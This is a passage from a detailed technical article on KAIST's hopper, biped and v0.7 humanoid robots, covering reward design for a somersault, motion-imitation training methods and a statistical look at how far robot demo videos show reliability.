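The team taught the hopper to do a forward somersault without a human or animal recording to copy. A companion study, *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, describes the method. Most of the difficulty lay in defining a somersault in the reward used to train the policy.

An obvious approach is to reward spinning the robot's body, which on the hopper means the thigh. In simulation, a policy trained with this reward learned to snap the robot's knee open and shut without ever leaving the ground. The thigh reached 8.7 radians per second, well over one turn a second, but the calf swung the other way and cancelled the rotation.

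The team then rewarded angular momentum, the amount of rotation in the robot as a whole. Opposing movements of the thigh and calf no longer counted, and the policy learned to take off. But the robot kept its leg extended in the air and turned too slowly to complete the rotation.

A diver who wants to spin faster tucks in their arms and legs. In flight, nothing outside the body can change its angular momentum (apart from a little air resistance), so bringing the mass closer to the centre makes the body turn faster. The relation is

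ω = L / I

where L is angular momentum, I is the moment of inertia, which measures how far the mass is spread from the centre, and ω is the rate at which the body as a whole turns. The study calls ω the centroidal angular velocity. A policy can raise it with a stronger push-off or a tighter tuck.

The team rewarded the successful policy for ω. Its two-second movement began with a 0.5-second take-off phase. For the next 0.55 seconds, the reward rose with its forward rotation speed, up to 10 radians per second. In the landing phase, the team penalised any remaining angular momentum. They multiplied the sum of the ordinary rewards, such as those for smooth commands and low torque, by 1 plus the somersault reward, so a fast spin raised the total most when the rest of the movement was also good.

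With this reward, the robot straightened its knee and pushed off through the heel, then folded its leg in the air. Folding the leg raised its rate of rotation by 43%, from 7.4 to 10.6 radians per second, enough for a full turn before landing. With the momentum reward, it reached only 4.8 radians per second.

The study attributes this difference mainly to the tuck, but the successful policy also pushed off harder. Its angular momentum was 6.0 newton-metre-seconds, compared with 4.3 for the policy rewarded for momentum itself. A rough calculation from the published values suggests that the extended robot would have turned at about 6.7 radians per second with the higher momentum, while the tighter tuck with the lower momentum would have produced about 7.5. The robot therefore needed both the harder push-off and the tighter tuck to reach 10.6.

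### Motor limits and a broken gear

The simulator reduced the available torque at high motor speeds, as it had for HOUND. During the somersault, this mattered when the knee straightened quickly at take-off and when it folded in the air. A policy trained without these limits completed the somersault in a simulator that also lacked them, but landed before finishing the turn under realistic limits. The team made this comparison only in simulation, whereas it had run both of HOUND's policies on the real robot.

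The real hopper completed its first somersault, but on the second attempt the landing broke the sun gear of an ankle actuator. Most of the load reached the gears within about 10 milliseconds of touchdown.

The policy already had a penalty for hitting the ground hard, but this was not enough to protect the gears, because the ankle linkage can pass most of the force of a moderate impact to one motor. The team therefore calculated how much torque each simulated impact sent back into the joints and penalised that directly. If the load went above a critical level, the simulator ended the attempt half the time, as if the robot had broken. Ending it every time would have given the policy less chance to explore early in training, when nearly all its landings were bad.

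With the new policy, the hopper landed on one corner of its foot and rolled onto the rest, which spread the impact over a longer time. With the old policy, it had landed flat, so a small error in the foot's angle could make it skid or twist unpredictably. On the real robot, the estimated peak load on the motor side of the ankle gears fell from about 21 to 17 newton-metres, and the hopper completed eight somersaults without breaking anything.

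A gear broke only once, on a second attempt, which is weak evidence of how often the old landing would have caused damage. The lower peak load is more convincing because it fits the change in how the foot landed, but the team had to estimate it from the joint's acceleration because the robot had no sensor to measure the force at its foot. The study also covers only one robot and one movement, and its somersault policy is separate from the one that hops on command.

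### The lower-body platform

KAIST announced the two-legged machine on 19 September 2025. The Asia Business Daily reported that the group had designed and made the motors, gears and motor drivers in-house, and had trained the controller in simulation with its own reinforcement learning algorithm. The hopper paper from May already included a drawing of the planned biped, so the two projects overlapped.

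No paper on the running legs accompanied the announcement. The Asia Business Daily named JongHun Choe (spelled "Jonghun Choi") as first author and said the results would appear at Humanoids 2025, a robotics conference in Seoul. According to KAIST's *Publications*, Choe's paper there was the one about the hopper, and it won the award for best oral paper. The somersault study appeared at another conference, CoRL 2025. The two papers document the gears and learning methods that came before the biped. The biped's performance figures come from KAIST's announcement and video.

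The robot's size is unclear. KAIST gave its height as 165 centimetres and its weight as 75 kilograms, exactly the same as the man whose proportions the group based its design on, but a pair of legs and a waist would normally be much shorter. The figures may be for the complete humanoid that the group was planning, in which case the legs alone would weigh less than 75 kilograms.

### Running on a treadmill

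KAIST reported a top speed of 3.25 metres per second for the platform on flat ground. That is about 12 kilometres per hour, or just over five minutes per kilometre.

The video shows the robot running on a treadmill in a laboratory, with cables attached. According to tech360.tv's *KAIST Humanoid Robot Showcases Advanced Mobility, Moonwalk*, it walked at 3.53 kilometres per hour, then ran at 9.36 and finally at 11.88 kilometres per hour (3.3 metres per second). The 3.3 on the video's label may be 3.25 rounded up. Popular Science later gave a speed of 12.6 kilometres per hour (3.5 metres per second) but did not describe a test.

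A treadmill is a fair way to measure speed. If the belt moves steadily and the robot stays in place, its legs have to move as they would on the ground, and the belt's speed is more reliable than an estimate from film. But a belt is flat and uniform, and the robot does not have to turn or brake. HOUND was slower on an athletics track than on a treadmill, and the platform might also have been slower outdoors.

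The cables make the result harder to judge, because a tight safety cable can carry some of the robot's weight or stop it from leaning, while a slack one does nothing until the robot falls. Some of the cables may also have supplied power or data, as the hopper's did.

### Walking blind

The same video shows the robot walking without cameras over scattered debris and up and down steps. KAIST's newsletter (2025) described this as the robot keeping its balance "even with its eyes closed". People also kicked and shoved the robot as it walked, and it returned to its path without falling. Tech360.tv mentions cables only for the treadmill run.

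If a blind robot's foot hits the front of a step, the leg stops before it reaches its target angle, and the policy has to lift it higher before the body tips over. If the foot lands on loose debris, the ankle turns and the body begins to lean. The hopper's policy inferred the height of the ground this way, although KAIST has not published the details of the platform's controller.

KAIST also said that the platform could overcome height differences of more than 30 centimetres, nearly twice the height of an ordinary stair and more than three times what the hopper had climbed. It gave this figure as a general measure of performance and did not link it to the blind tests. To climb a step that high, a blind robot would need either to lift its feet very high in every stride or to recover after hitting the step.

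The kicks and debris are good evidence that the controller could respond to unrehearsed events, because the robot had no warning before a push. These results are harder to compare with those of other robots, because the strength of a kick is unknown unless someone measures it, and a two-minute video leaves out any failed attempts.

### Duck walk, bounds and moonwalk

The other movements in the video test different parts of the leg. In the duck walk, the robot moved forward with its knees deeply bent. This position quickly tires people, and is demanding for motors too, because a bent knee needs constant torque, while a straight leg carries weight almost directly through its bones or frame. When the hopper's knee is bent at a right angle, it is about 27 centimetres in front of a straight line from hip to ankle. If one such leg carried 75 kilograms, its knee would have to supply nearly 200 newton-metres,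 more than half of the hopper's maximum, for as long as the robot stayed down.

The robot also bounded forward on straight legs, a drill athletes use to train power and coordination. The knees do little in this drill, so the hips and ankles have to produce most of the movement. Many walking robots keep their knees slightly bent because a fully straight leg cannot extend further to reach ground that is lower than expected. Choe and colleagues had designed the hopper's knee to straighten completely so that the later biped could walk more like a person.

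In the moonwalk, which opens and closes the video, a dancer seems to walk forwards while gliding backwards. One foot holds the weight while the other slides back, and then they swap. The robot performed it on a conveyor platform, according to tech360.tv.

Sliding is unusual for a walking robot. The hopper lost reward whenever its foot slipped, since a slip normally leads to a fall. A moonwalk needs one foot to slide while the other grips, so the group probably trained it with a different reward from the hopper's. The video showed the moonwalk only on a smooth belt, and a policy that slides well there may stick or stumble on a rougher surface.

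### Targets and partners

KAIST's targets for the next stage were a speed of 4.0 metres per second, steps of more than 40 centimetres, and climbing a ladder.

Raising the running speed from 3.25 to 4.0 metres per second, an increase of 23%, would leave the robot less time to push on the ground in each stride. If the body travels half a metre while a foot is down, the contact would shorten from about 0.15 seconds to 0.125. The motors would also have less torque available at the higher speed.

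Higher steps mainly require strength and flexibility. If the platform's legs have the hopper's proportions, and the robot puts one foot on a step with its other leg straight and its hip directly above the raised ankle, the upper knee must bend about 106 degrees for a 30-centimetre step and 124 degrees for a 40-centimetre one. The hopper's knee can bend up to 130 degrees. Lifting 75 kilograms from that position on one leg would take about 240 newton-metres, three-quarters of the hopper knee's peak torque, although the robot could reduce this by leaning forward or pushing off with its back foot.

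A robot cannot climb a ladder safely with legs alone, so several other laboratories were to help the group add an upper body. Jemin Hwangbo's team at KAIST was responsible for the arms, and Sangbae Kim's team at MIT, where Park had once worked, was responsible for the hands. Hyun Myung's group in KAIST's School of Electrical Engineering was to work on how the robot would locate itself and plan a route. Jaehwan Lim's team was to develop the software for handling objects by sight. The Asia Business Daily also lists a Professor Jaechul Kim, but this seems to be a misreading of the name of Lim's department, which Inspenet gives as the Kim Jaechul School of AI.

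South Korea's Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy funded the project under a programme for "dexterous and agile" humanoids in industry. The group wanted the finished robot to carry heavy objects, turn valves and cranks, open doors and push carts, often while walking. A cart or a heavy box pushes back on the robot's hands, and the legs have to balance that force as well as the robot's own weight.

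## Late 2025 to early 2026: learning whole-body movement from human recordings

A robot with a torso and arms has far more movement to define than a pair of legs. The KAIST hopper had only three joints, and the team still went through three rewards before it learned a somersault. A recording of a person already shows how the arms swing in a run, how far the trunk leans into a turn and where the arms go during a kick, all of which a hand-written reward would have to describe.

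According to James-Rodil, KAIST's researchers first trained v0.7 in simulation, using reinforcement learning and human movement data. James-Rodil does not say whose movements they used, or how. Tech Edition credits "Physical AI", a broad label for AI that acts in the physical world, not a training method. In its account of the lower-body platform's earlier moonwalk, tech360.tv mentions reinforcement learning in simulation but no human data, so it is unclear when the group began to use recordings.

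The group has not published how it trained v0.7. In the standard method, engineers retarget a recorded movement to the robot, then train a policy to follow it. Frey and colleagues, including Park, describe these core steps as common practice. KAIST probably did something similar, although its version could differ at any step.

### A method from animation

The method comes from computer animation. An animator can replay a recorded movement on a character, but the character will not react when something knocks it off balance. Characters trained only by reinforcement learning do react, but they often move oddly.

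In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) combined the two by rewarding a simulated character for resembling a recording. Their 1.62-metre, 45-kilogram humanoid learned to run, jump, kick and do a backflip, each from a clip a few seconds long. Out of a maximum reward of 1, it scored 0.95 for running, 0.85 for the kick and 0.49 for a front flip. Learning the kick, which lasted about a second and a half, took 50 million training samples, or about 19 days of continuous practice at 30 decisions a second.

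The team could also add a reward for achieving a goal, such as striking a randomly placed target with a foot, and the character could learn to do this while still moving like the person in the recording. The team did all of this in simulation, where sensors are exact and motors never overheat.

### Recording and retargeting

Engineers first need a recording of human movement. Motion capture is the most accurate method, but ordinary video can be enough. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) filmed people jumping, kicking and imitating famous athletes' celebrations, then used software to estimate their movements in three dimensions. These estimates contain errors, so the team had a simulated human body imitate each movement and kept only the movements it could perform. Boston Dynamics has used animation as well as motion capture to train Atlas.

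Gao and colleagues next retargeted the movement to the Unitree G1. They matched 12 parts of an adjustable digital model of the human body to parts of the robot, then changed the model's proportions until the matching parts were as close as possible in a resting pose. Finally, they adjusted the robot's pose throughout the movement to keep those parts close together.

Retargeting fits the geometry of a movement but not its physics. The G1 is 1.35 metres tall, three-quarters the height of a 1.8-metre person, so an 80-centimetre step becomes a 60-centimetre one. A jump is harder to shrink, because gravity stays the same. A person who spends 0.4 seconds in the air rises about 20 centimetres. If the robot rises 15 centimetres, it lands after 0.35 seconds, while the retargeted recording still shows it in the air. The policy has to make the robot either jump higher than it does in the recording or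 land early.

A retargeted movement also doesn't include the commands needed to produce it. It gives the knee's angle at each moment, but not the torque needed to hold that angle as the robot lands on that leg. The policy has to learn the commands through trial and error.

### The tracking reward

In motion tracking, the policy earns more reward the more closely the robot matches the recording at each moment. Peng and colleagues used this formula:

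reward = 0.65 × exp(−2 × J) + 0.1 × exp(−0.1 × S) + 0.15 × exp(−40 × H) + 0.1 × exp(−10 × C)

J measures errors in joint orientation, S in joint speed, H in the position of the hands and feet, and C in the position of the centre of mass. Each is a sum of squared differences from the recording. The four weights add up to 1, so a perfect match earns a reward of 1.

If one foot is 10 centimetres out of place and the other foot and both hands are exactly right, H is 0.1² = 0.01. The third term is then 0.15 × exp(−0.4), or about 0.10 out of a possible 0.15. If the foot is 20 centimetres off, the term falls to 0.03, and at 50 centimetres it is practically zero.

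The exponential limits how much any one error can reduce the reward. A badly misplaced foot lowers it by at most 0.15, so the policy can still get most of the reward by keeping the rest of the body right. But the term is also almost flat when the error is large. Moving a foot from 60 to 50 centimetres from its target adds almost no reward, so the policy gets little guidance until the foot is already close.

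Later teams changed the details of the formula but kept its form. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) adds four equally weighted exponentials, for errors in position, orientation, speed and rotation speed. It subtracts only three penalties, for nearing joint limits, jerky commands and collisions between parts of the robot. It also measures the limbs relative to the robot's torso, so a robot pushed half a metre to the left can finish the movement from its new position without losing reward for every limb.

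The policy also needs an input indicating which part of the movement comes next. Gao and colleagues gave it the robot's proprioception and a number that rises from 0 at the start of the movement to 1 at the end.

### A year of practice in four hours

A policy that always starts a backflip from the beginning may never learn it. Early in training it cannot land, so every jump ends in a fall and receives less reward than standing still. Peng and colleagues therefore started each attempt at a random point in the recording, with the simulated body matching the recorded pose and speed at that point. Some attempts began in mid-air just before the landing, so the policy could learn to land before learning to take off.

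They also stopped an attempt when the character fell, because otherwise it would have spent much of its early practice struggling on the ground. Gao and colleagues stopped an attempt when the robot strayed too far from the recording, and reduced the allowed distance from 1.5 metres to 0.3 metres as training went on.

Training on a long recording can waste time on parts the policy can already do. Liao and colleagues divided their recordings into one-second pieces and started training attempts more often from the pieces where the policy tended to fail. This halved the training needed to learn a short goal celebration. In three long recordings, a policy trained without this method was still getting stuck at a cartwheel, a spinning jump or a balancing pose after 30,000 rounds of training. With the method, the policy completed all three after 8,000 to 10,000 rounds.

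This much practice is feasible because simulators can run many robots at once. If the year of practice that Popular Science described is the total for all 400 of Park's simulated robots, each one practices for about 22 hours in four hours, which is 5.5 times real time.

If each copy practised for a whole year, it would have to run at about 2,200 times real time, which is much less plausible for a simulator that computes every contact between foot and floor. A combined year is about 19 times the practice Peng and colleagues needed for their kick. Park was describing the laboratory's training in general, so the figures may not apply to v0.7.

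### Preparing the policy for a real robot

Like the Caltech team, which varied friction, mass and motor properties, Gao and colleagues deliberately varied the conditions in their simulator. They set the coefficient of friction between 0.2 (slippery) and 1.1 (very grippy), delayed the policy's commands by 20 to 40 milliseconds, and pushed the robot every 10 seconds. At 50 commands a second, this delay makes each command take effect one or two cycles late. Liao and colleagues also varied friction, along with small calibration errors in the joints and the position of the torso's centre of mass.

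Too much variation can make a policy learn only small, cautious movements, so Liao and colleagues kept their list of variations short. They put more effort into modelling the robot accurately, as Park's group did with its motor limits.

The stiffness of the joints matters too. Characters in animation often have very stiff joints, which hold a pose precisely. On a real robot, stiff joints amplify sensor noise and absorb impacts poorly. Liao and colleagues set the stiffness of each joint with the rule

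stiffness = reflected inertia × (2π × 10)²

where the 10 is a frequency of 10 cycles a second, which gives a fairly soft joint. This rule shows another benefit of low gear ratios. HOUND's knee, with its ratio of about 7.9, would get a stiffness of about 220 newton-metres per radian, so an error of one degree would produce a torque of about 4 newton-metres. With the same motor and a ratio of 100, the stiffness would be about 35,000, and the same error would call for 600 newton-metres, nearly twice the peak torque of the hopper's knee.

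### ASAP: correcting the simulator with a real robot

Gao and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and the chip company NVIDIA, found that their policies worked on a real G1 but followed the recordings poorly, so they used the robot's mistakes to correct the simulator.

The team recorded the G1 as it performed a movement, then sent the same commands to the simulated robot, whose movement soon diverged from the recording. They trained a second network to adjust the commands inside the simulator until the simulated robot moved like the real one. For example, if the simulated motors were too strong, the network learned to weaken the commands, so that a jump that failed in reality also failed in simulation. The team then trained the original policy further in this corrected simulator. They ran only the improved policy on the real robot, because the real motors already had the weaknesses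 that the second network imitated.

Lindahl (2025) reports in *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility* that the team had also explored measuring the robot's physical properties and learning a complete model of how it moves. The paper compares ASAP with similar alternatives by training in one simulator and testing in another that stands in for reality. In one test on the hardest movements, the average position error was 129 millimetres with ASAP and 175 without any correction. The two alternatives did worse than no correction, at 186 and 190.

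Correcting all 23 joints with this method would have taken more than 400 recordings of the real robot. Fast movements overheated the motors, and two G1s broke during data collection, so the team settled for 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints, which the G1 moves through a linkage that is hard to simulate. The KAIST hopper also has linkages in its ankle, so Park's group may face a similar problem.

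The correction still made the robot's movements more accurate. During a kick, the average distance between the robot's body parts and their correct positions fell from 61 to 50 millimetres. For the "Silencer", a celebration by the basketball player LeBron James that involves balancing on one leg, it fell from 159 to 112 millimetres. The second result is more informative because the team had not used that movement to train the correction. The G1 also jumped forward more than a metre. But the team published measured comparisons on the real robot for only these two movements, and collecting the data required a motion capture system, which would be hard to use on a soccer field.

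### BeyondMimic: long and varied movements

Liao and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University achieved more with a simpler method. They did not correct the simulator with recordings of the robot, and they used the same training settings for every movement. They chose 25 recordings of about three minutes each from a public collection, covering walking, running, dancing, fighting and falling. Their policies completed all 25 in a second simulator.

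The team had little space for testing, so it picked 29 difficult clips from these recordings for the real G1. The robot hopped on one leg, did two consecutive cartwheels, sprinted out and back, and jumped forward while spinning a full turn. It also danced the Charleston and moonwalked. It repeated some short movements, including a side kick, five times in a row. The policy ran on the robot's own processor, and no external cameras tracked the robot.

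These results make the reports about v0.7 plausible, because by August 2025 a commercial humanoid could already sprint, jump, kick and moonwalk after training on human recordings. A moonwalk alone is therefore not evidence of a new method. The main gap in the evidence is that the team does not report how often each movement succeeded on the real robot. It mentions that the robot occasionally failed when it misjudged its own position and speed, particularly while getting up from the ground.

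A tracking policy can only repeat its recordings, so Liao and colleagues also trained a second kind of policy that an operator could steer. They ran several tracking policies in simulation and trained a diffusion model on the resulting examples. A diffusion model starts with random numbers and turns them, in small steps, into something that resembles its training examples. This one produced a short plan of future movements and commands. At each of these steps, the team nudged the plan towards a goal, such as the speed set on a joystick or a path around an obstacle.

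This let the robot combine movements without new training, but it was less mature than the tracking. In 50 test runs, the best version followed a sequence of joystick commands 80% of the time. The method also needed a separate computer and a motion capture system, and it had trouble switching between very different skills. A robot that runs, stops and kicks in one take therefore needs either a recording of the whole sequence or a good way to switch between policies. Gao and colleagues used a separate walking policy to keep the G1 balanced between movements.

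### What a moonwalk demands

In a moonwalk, the dancer stands on the ball of one foot with the heel raised and slides the other foot flat along the floor. To swap feet, the dancer raises the heel of the rear foot, shifts weight onto it and lowers the other heel. The illusion works because the foot that seems to push the dancer forwards stays still.

Friction on each foot depends on the weight it carries:

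maximum friction force = coefficient of friction × load on the foot

A 75-kilogram robot weighs about 736 newtons. Suppose it puts 90% of its weight on the supporting foot and 10% on the sliding one, and the coefficient of friction is 0.5. The friction on the sliding foot is then about 37 newtons, while the supporting foot can resist up to 331 newtons before it slips. If the robot shared its weight equally between its feet, either could slide.

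Cameras record the position of both feet but not the load on each, and two dancers with their feet in the same positions could be distributing their weight quite differently. The policy has to find a workable distribution by trial and error, and the result depends on the friction in the simulator.

If the real friction coefficient is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the drag rises from 37 to 59 newtons. The floor pushes the sliding foot forwards and the supporting foot backwards. Because the feet are side by side, these forces twist the robot. With the feet 20 centimetres apart, the twist grows from about 7 to 12 newton-metres. A foot also usually needs a stronger push to start sliding than to keep sliding. If it sticks, it falls behind its target, the joint controllers push harder, and the foot may jerk free.

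Varying the friction during training helps with this. Over the range that Gao and colleagues used, the drag in the example would vary from 15 to 81 newtons. A policy could reduce this variation by putting less weight on the sliding foot. If that foot carried 2% of the robot's weight, the drag would stay between 3 and 16 newtons, although balancing almost entirely on the other foot is harder.

Gao and colleagues penalised slipping feet, as the KAIST team did with the hopper. Liao and colleagues did not, and their G1 moonwalked with the same settings it used for everything else. Sliding can also cause errors in a robot's estimate of its own speed, because many robots calculate it by assuming that a foot on the ground is still.

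### DynaFlow: commands from movement alone

Park's group has published its own method for learning from recordings, though not for a humanoid. *DynaFlow* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to learn from demonstrations that record how a body moves but not the commands that moved it, as is the case with most recordings of people and animals.

DynaFlow uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method. In training, the computer mixes a recorded movement with random noise:

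mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × recording

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recording. If a knee angle is 0.3 radians in the recording and the random value is 0.9, the mixture halfway between them is 0.6. A network is given the mixture and learns to recover the recorded movement. After training, it can start from pure noise and produce a new movement similar to the recorded ones.

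An ordinary network of this kind can produce impossible movements, such as a foot that passes through the floor. Lee and colleagues prevented this by putting a simulator at the end of the network. The network outputs a sequence of 16 joint commands, and the simulator calculates how the robot would move in response. Training compares this simulated movement with the recording. The simulated movement always obeys the simulator's physics, and the commands are ready to send to a robot.

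The simulator also has to be differentiable, meaning it can calculate how a small change in each command would change the movement. For example, if a foot ends up 2 centimetres too low and raising one knee command by 0.01 radians would lift it by 0.4 centimetres, training can increase that command by about 0.05 radians. Reinforcement learning has to find such corrections by trying different commands and comparing the rewards.

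The team tested the method on two datasets. One contained about 12,000 simulated runs of a four-legged robot, each five seconds long. The other was a single 2.54-second recording of a galloping German Shepherd, retargeted to the robot. The retargeted gallop was physically impossible, and the robot's feet sank up to 5 centimetres into the ground.

In the simulated runs, ordinary flow matching made small physical errors that accumulated until a controller could no longer follow its plans. DynaFlow made almost no such errors and performed as well as a model trained on the correct commands. The difference was larger for the dog. Of the methods compared, only DynaFlow produced a movement that was both physically possible and close to the recording. The controller used to test the plans relied on the same kind of simulation, so the hardware tests are stronger evidence.

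The hardware was a Unitree Go1, a small commercial four-legged robot. It trotted and bounded at up to 2 metres per second, and switched between the two gaits at 1.5 metres per second, although the training data contained no such switches. In the hardest test, the team generated nine seconds of commands in advance and sent them to the robot without any correction. The Go1 covered 4 metres and stayed within a corridor 1 metre wide. Small errors normally add up quickly without correction, so the simulated and real robots must have behaved very similarly.

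The Go1 also galloped like the dog, lifting its feet at the right points in the stride and rocking its body less. A motion capture system measured the robot's speed in this test.

Press accounts connect DynaFlow with the humanoid. James-Rodil describes DynaFlow as a system under development that could let a worker show a robot a task once and have the robot repeat it. The experiments support a much narrower claim, that DynaFlow learned a gallop for a four-legged robot from a single retargeted demonstration, with no tools or objects to handle. Lee and colleagues list humanoids as future work, and nothing published shows that the group used DynaFlow to train v0.7.

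## March and April 2026: the field test and what it proves

v0.7 was running on a soccer field by late March 2026. KAIST has not given a date for the test, but by 25 March Tech Edition was describing the video as newly released. A wider audience heard about the test in April.

Press accounts credit different groups for the robot. James-Rodil credits Park's team, while Popular Science credits the Hubo Lab. The two are consistent, because Park also runs the research centre that is home to HUBO. Tech Edition credits Park's laboratory too, but places the robot in a programme on collaborative intelligence under Young Jae Jang, another KAIST professor. KAIST itself lists the humanoid among the robots of Park's laboratory.

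The mix-up may come from the label "Physical AI", which KAIST uses for several projects. KAIST's *World's First AI-Managed Unmanned Factory Implemented*, also from March 2026, applies the label to a test factory whose equipment includes humanoid robots. *배충식 KAIST 총장, 아이언맨 되다* (정, 2026), an article on the Korean news site inews24, reports that Park's group was one of five teams at Physical AI Korea 2026, an event the university held in October.

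### From the run to the kick

Tech Edition lists walking, jogging, jumping, a moonwalk and a kick towards a goal. James-Rodil adds a change of direction and calls the run a sprint. "Jogging" is more accurate, because even the highest reported speed for the group's two-legged robots is an ordinary pace for a recreational runner.

On a field, unlike on the 2025 treadmill, the legs also have to accelerate and stop the whole body. To go from rest to 3.25 metres per second in three seconds, a robot must lean forward about six degrees, and to stop as quickly it must lean back by a similar amount.

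The change of direction is the clearest advance on the 2025 video, in which the legs ran only in a straight line. A runner on a curve has to lean inwards, by an angle that follows from

tan(lean) = speed² / (g × radius)

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 3 metres per second on a curve with a radius of 3 metres, the lean is 17 degrees. At half the speed it is only about 4 degrees. The right-hand side is also the coefficient of friction that the foot needs to avoid slipping, which is about 0.3 for the faster turn.

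James-Rodil writes that the robot changed direction "without hesitation", but gives neither its speed nor the angle of the turn. A sharp turn at full speed is unlikely. To turn a right angle in one step at 3 metres per second, with 0.2 seconds of contact and 0.1 seconds of flight, a robot would need a coefficient of friction of about 1.4. A flat sole on grass would normally have much less grip than that. The robot must have slowed down, turned by a smaller angle or taken several steps to turn.

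Neither Tech Edition nor James-Rodil gives a height for the jump. A viewer can estimate it by counting frames, because

height = g × (time in the air)² / 8

if the robot lands in the same posture in which it took off. At 30 frames a second, 12 frames in the air mean 0.4 seconds and a rise of 20 centimetres. Miscounting by one frame changes the answer by three or four centimetres. The gap between the feet and the ground is a poorer guide, since a robot can raise its feet by bending its knees without its body going any higher.

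KAIST had already announced a moonwalking robot in September 2025, in a release titled *Next-Generation Humanoid Robot Capable of Moonwalk Developed*. The upper body is new, and the robot now has to keep it steady above the sliding feet. Neither James-Rodil nor Tech Edition describes the surface on which v0.7 danced, so it is unclear whether it had more friction than the smooth belt used in 2025.

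The kick is mainly a test of balance. A soccer ball weighs about 0.43 kilograms, so kicking it at 10 metres per second gives it 4.3 newton-seconds of momentum. The recoil would change the speed of a 75-kilogram robot by 6 centimetres per second. Swinging the leg disturbs the robot more. If v0.7 has a calf as heavy as the hopper's, and the middle of the calf swings at 4 metres per second, the calf alone carries about 16 newton-seconds. The robot has to start and stop that swing while standing on the other leg.

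A kick towards a goal is weak evidence of accurate aim. A full-size goal is 7.32 metres wide, so a ball kicked from the penalty spot, 11 metres away, can be up to 18 degrees off centre and still go in. James-Rodil and Tech Edition don't report the distance of the shot or whether it scored.

### Where the numbers come from

Tech Edition gives no measurements of the robot at all. James-Rodil gives several, and they match the figures that KAIST had announced for the lower-body platform six months earlier, as The Asia Business Daily reported them:

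| James-Rodil, April 2026 | In metric units | KAIST, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 miles per hour | 3.26 metres per second | 3.25 metres per second |
| 5 feet 5 inches | 165 centimetres | 165 centimetres |
| 165 pounds | 74.8 kilograms | 75 kilograms |
| Steps taller than a foot | More than 30.5 centimetres | More than 30 centimetres |

Four matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so James-Rodil's figures almost certainly come from the 2025 announcement rather than the field test.

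It was already unclear in 2025 whether the 75-kilogram weight included an upper body. If it did not, v0.7 probably weighs more than James-Rodil reports, and the extra weight high on the body would change how fast the robot could run.

Popular Science gives a higher figure of 3.5 metres per second for "humanoid legs". This figure may come from a later test of the platform or refer to v0.7, but the article does not connect it with a soccer field.

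Nobody has published a speed for v0.7 on the field, whereas KAIST gives the time and average speed for HOUND's 100-metre record.

Viewers can make a rough estimate of the robot's speed from footage of a full-size football field, because the lines have standard spacings. The penalty area is 16.5 metres deep, so a robot that covers that distance in 5.1 seconds is moving at about 3.25 metres per second. If the viewer misjudges the robot's position by half a metre at each end, the true speed could be from about 3.0 to 3.4 metres per second.

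This works only if the clip plays at normal speed, which can be checked by timing a falling object. An object dropped from rest takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, or between 13 and 14 frames at 30 frames a second. If a ball falls a metre in nine frames, someone has sped up the clip to 1.5 times normal speed, and the robot appears to move 1.5 times as fast as it really did.

### Is the movement repeatable?

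James-Rodil makes the strongest claim about the test, that the robot could do all this "over and over", but earlier in the same article writes more cautiously of how repeatable the movement "appears". The claim is a columnist's impression of a video. Neither James-Rodil nor Tech Edition reports how many attempts or falls there were, and KAIST has not published either number.

A robot's reliability is hard to judge from videos. IEEE SMC (2025), the systems and cybernetics society of the engineering association IEEE, warns that developers often demonstrate humanoids under curated conditions, and that a robot that succeeds in a short demonstration may not do as well in sustained use. IEEE Spectrum's *Video Friday*, a weekly selection of robot clips, joked about this in a comment on a humanoid from the Chinese company LimX Dynamics: "I never trust videos demos where it works really well once".

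KAIST's own hopper illustrates the problem. Its first somersault succeeded but its second broke a gear, and a video of only the first would have shown no fault.

Even a long run of successes proves less than one might expect. Suppose a robot succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and one attempt does not affect the next. The probability of n successes in a row is then pⁿ. A robot that succeeds 74% of the time has a 5% chance of ten in a row, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. By the usual 95% standard, ten successes in ten attempts therefore rule out only success rates below 74%. The general formula is

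lowest compatible success rate = 0.05^(1/n)

which gives these values:

| Successes in a row | Lowest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | Just over 95% |
| 299 | Just over 99% |

To show that a robot succeeds more than 95% of the time, a team needs 59 successes without a failure, or 93 attempts if one fails. HOUND's nine completed runs out of nine are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and the hopper's eight somersaults with one as low as 69%, though the true rates could be much higher. We can't calculate a similar limit for v0.7 because it has no such count.

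The calculation also assumes that the team reports every attempt. If the team films ten attempts and publishes the best, a robot that succeeds 20% of the time still has an 89% chance of producing a good clip. The number of successes in a video therefore means little without the number of failures left out.

A long take without cuts is better evidence that a robot is reliable than separate clips are. If a robot manages each of five actions half the time, a team that films the actions separately needs ten attempts on average to get all five. If the team wants all five in one take, and starts again after every failure, it needs 32 takes on average. A long take still doesn't prove the robot is reliable, because the team could have kept trying until one worked.

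In one sense the run does contain repetition, because the robot could fall at any step. If it takes 40 steps in a row without falling, the risk of a fall is probably below about 7% per step. This is a weak guarantee, since even with a 1% risk per step, a robot would complete a 100-step run only 37% of the time.

Repeated attempts on one afternoon are also less independent than the formula assumes, because they share the same dry field, the same ball and the same engineers. Sixty successes would be strong evidence about that field on that day, but much weaker evidence about wet grass. Later attempts can also be harder, since the motors heat up and the battery voltage falls, which reduces the torque available at high speed.

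A live demonstration in October 2026 adds a little evidence. *국감 현장에서 '문워크' 춘 휴머노이드* (정, 2026) describes a parliamentary audit at KAIST on 20 October, where the lawmaker Hwang Jung-a lightly pushed a humanoid. The robot regained its posture, then moonwalked out of the room to a Michael Jackson song. *황정아 의원, 국감장서 KAIST 휴머노이드 소개…문워크 춤도* (박, 2026), an article on ZDNet Korea, confirms that Park's laboratory built the robot.

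By the time of the audit, the moonwalk was reliable enough for the group to risk it live in front of lawmakers, where they could not edit out a failure. But the audit was seven months after the video, and the robot may have been a later version. It also did not have to run, jump or kick at the audit.

### How the robot found the ball

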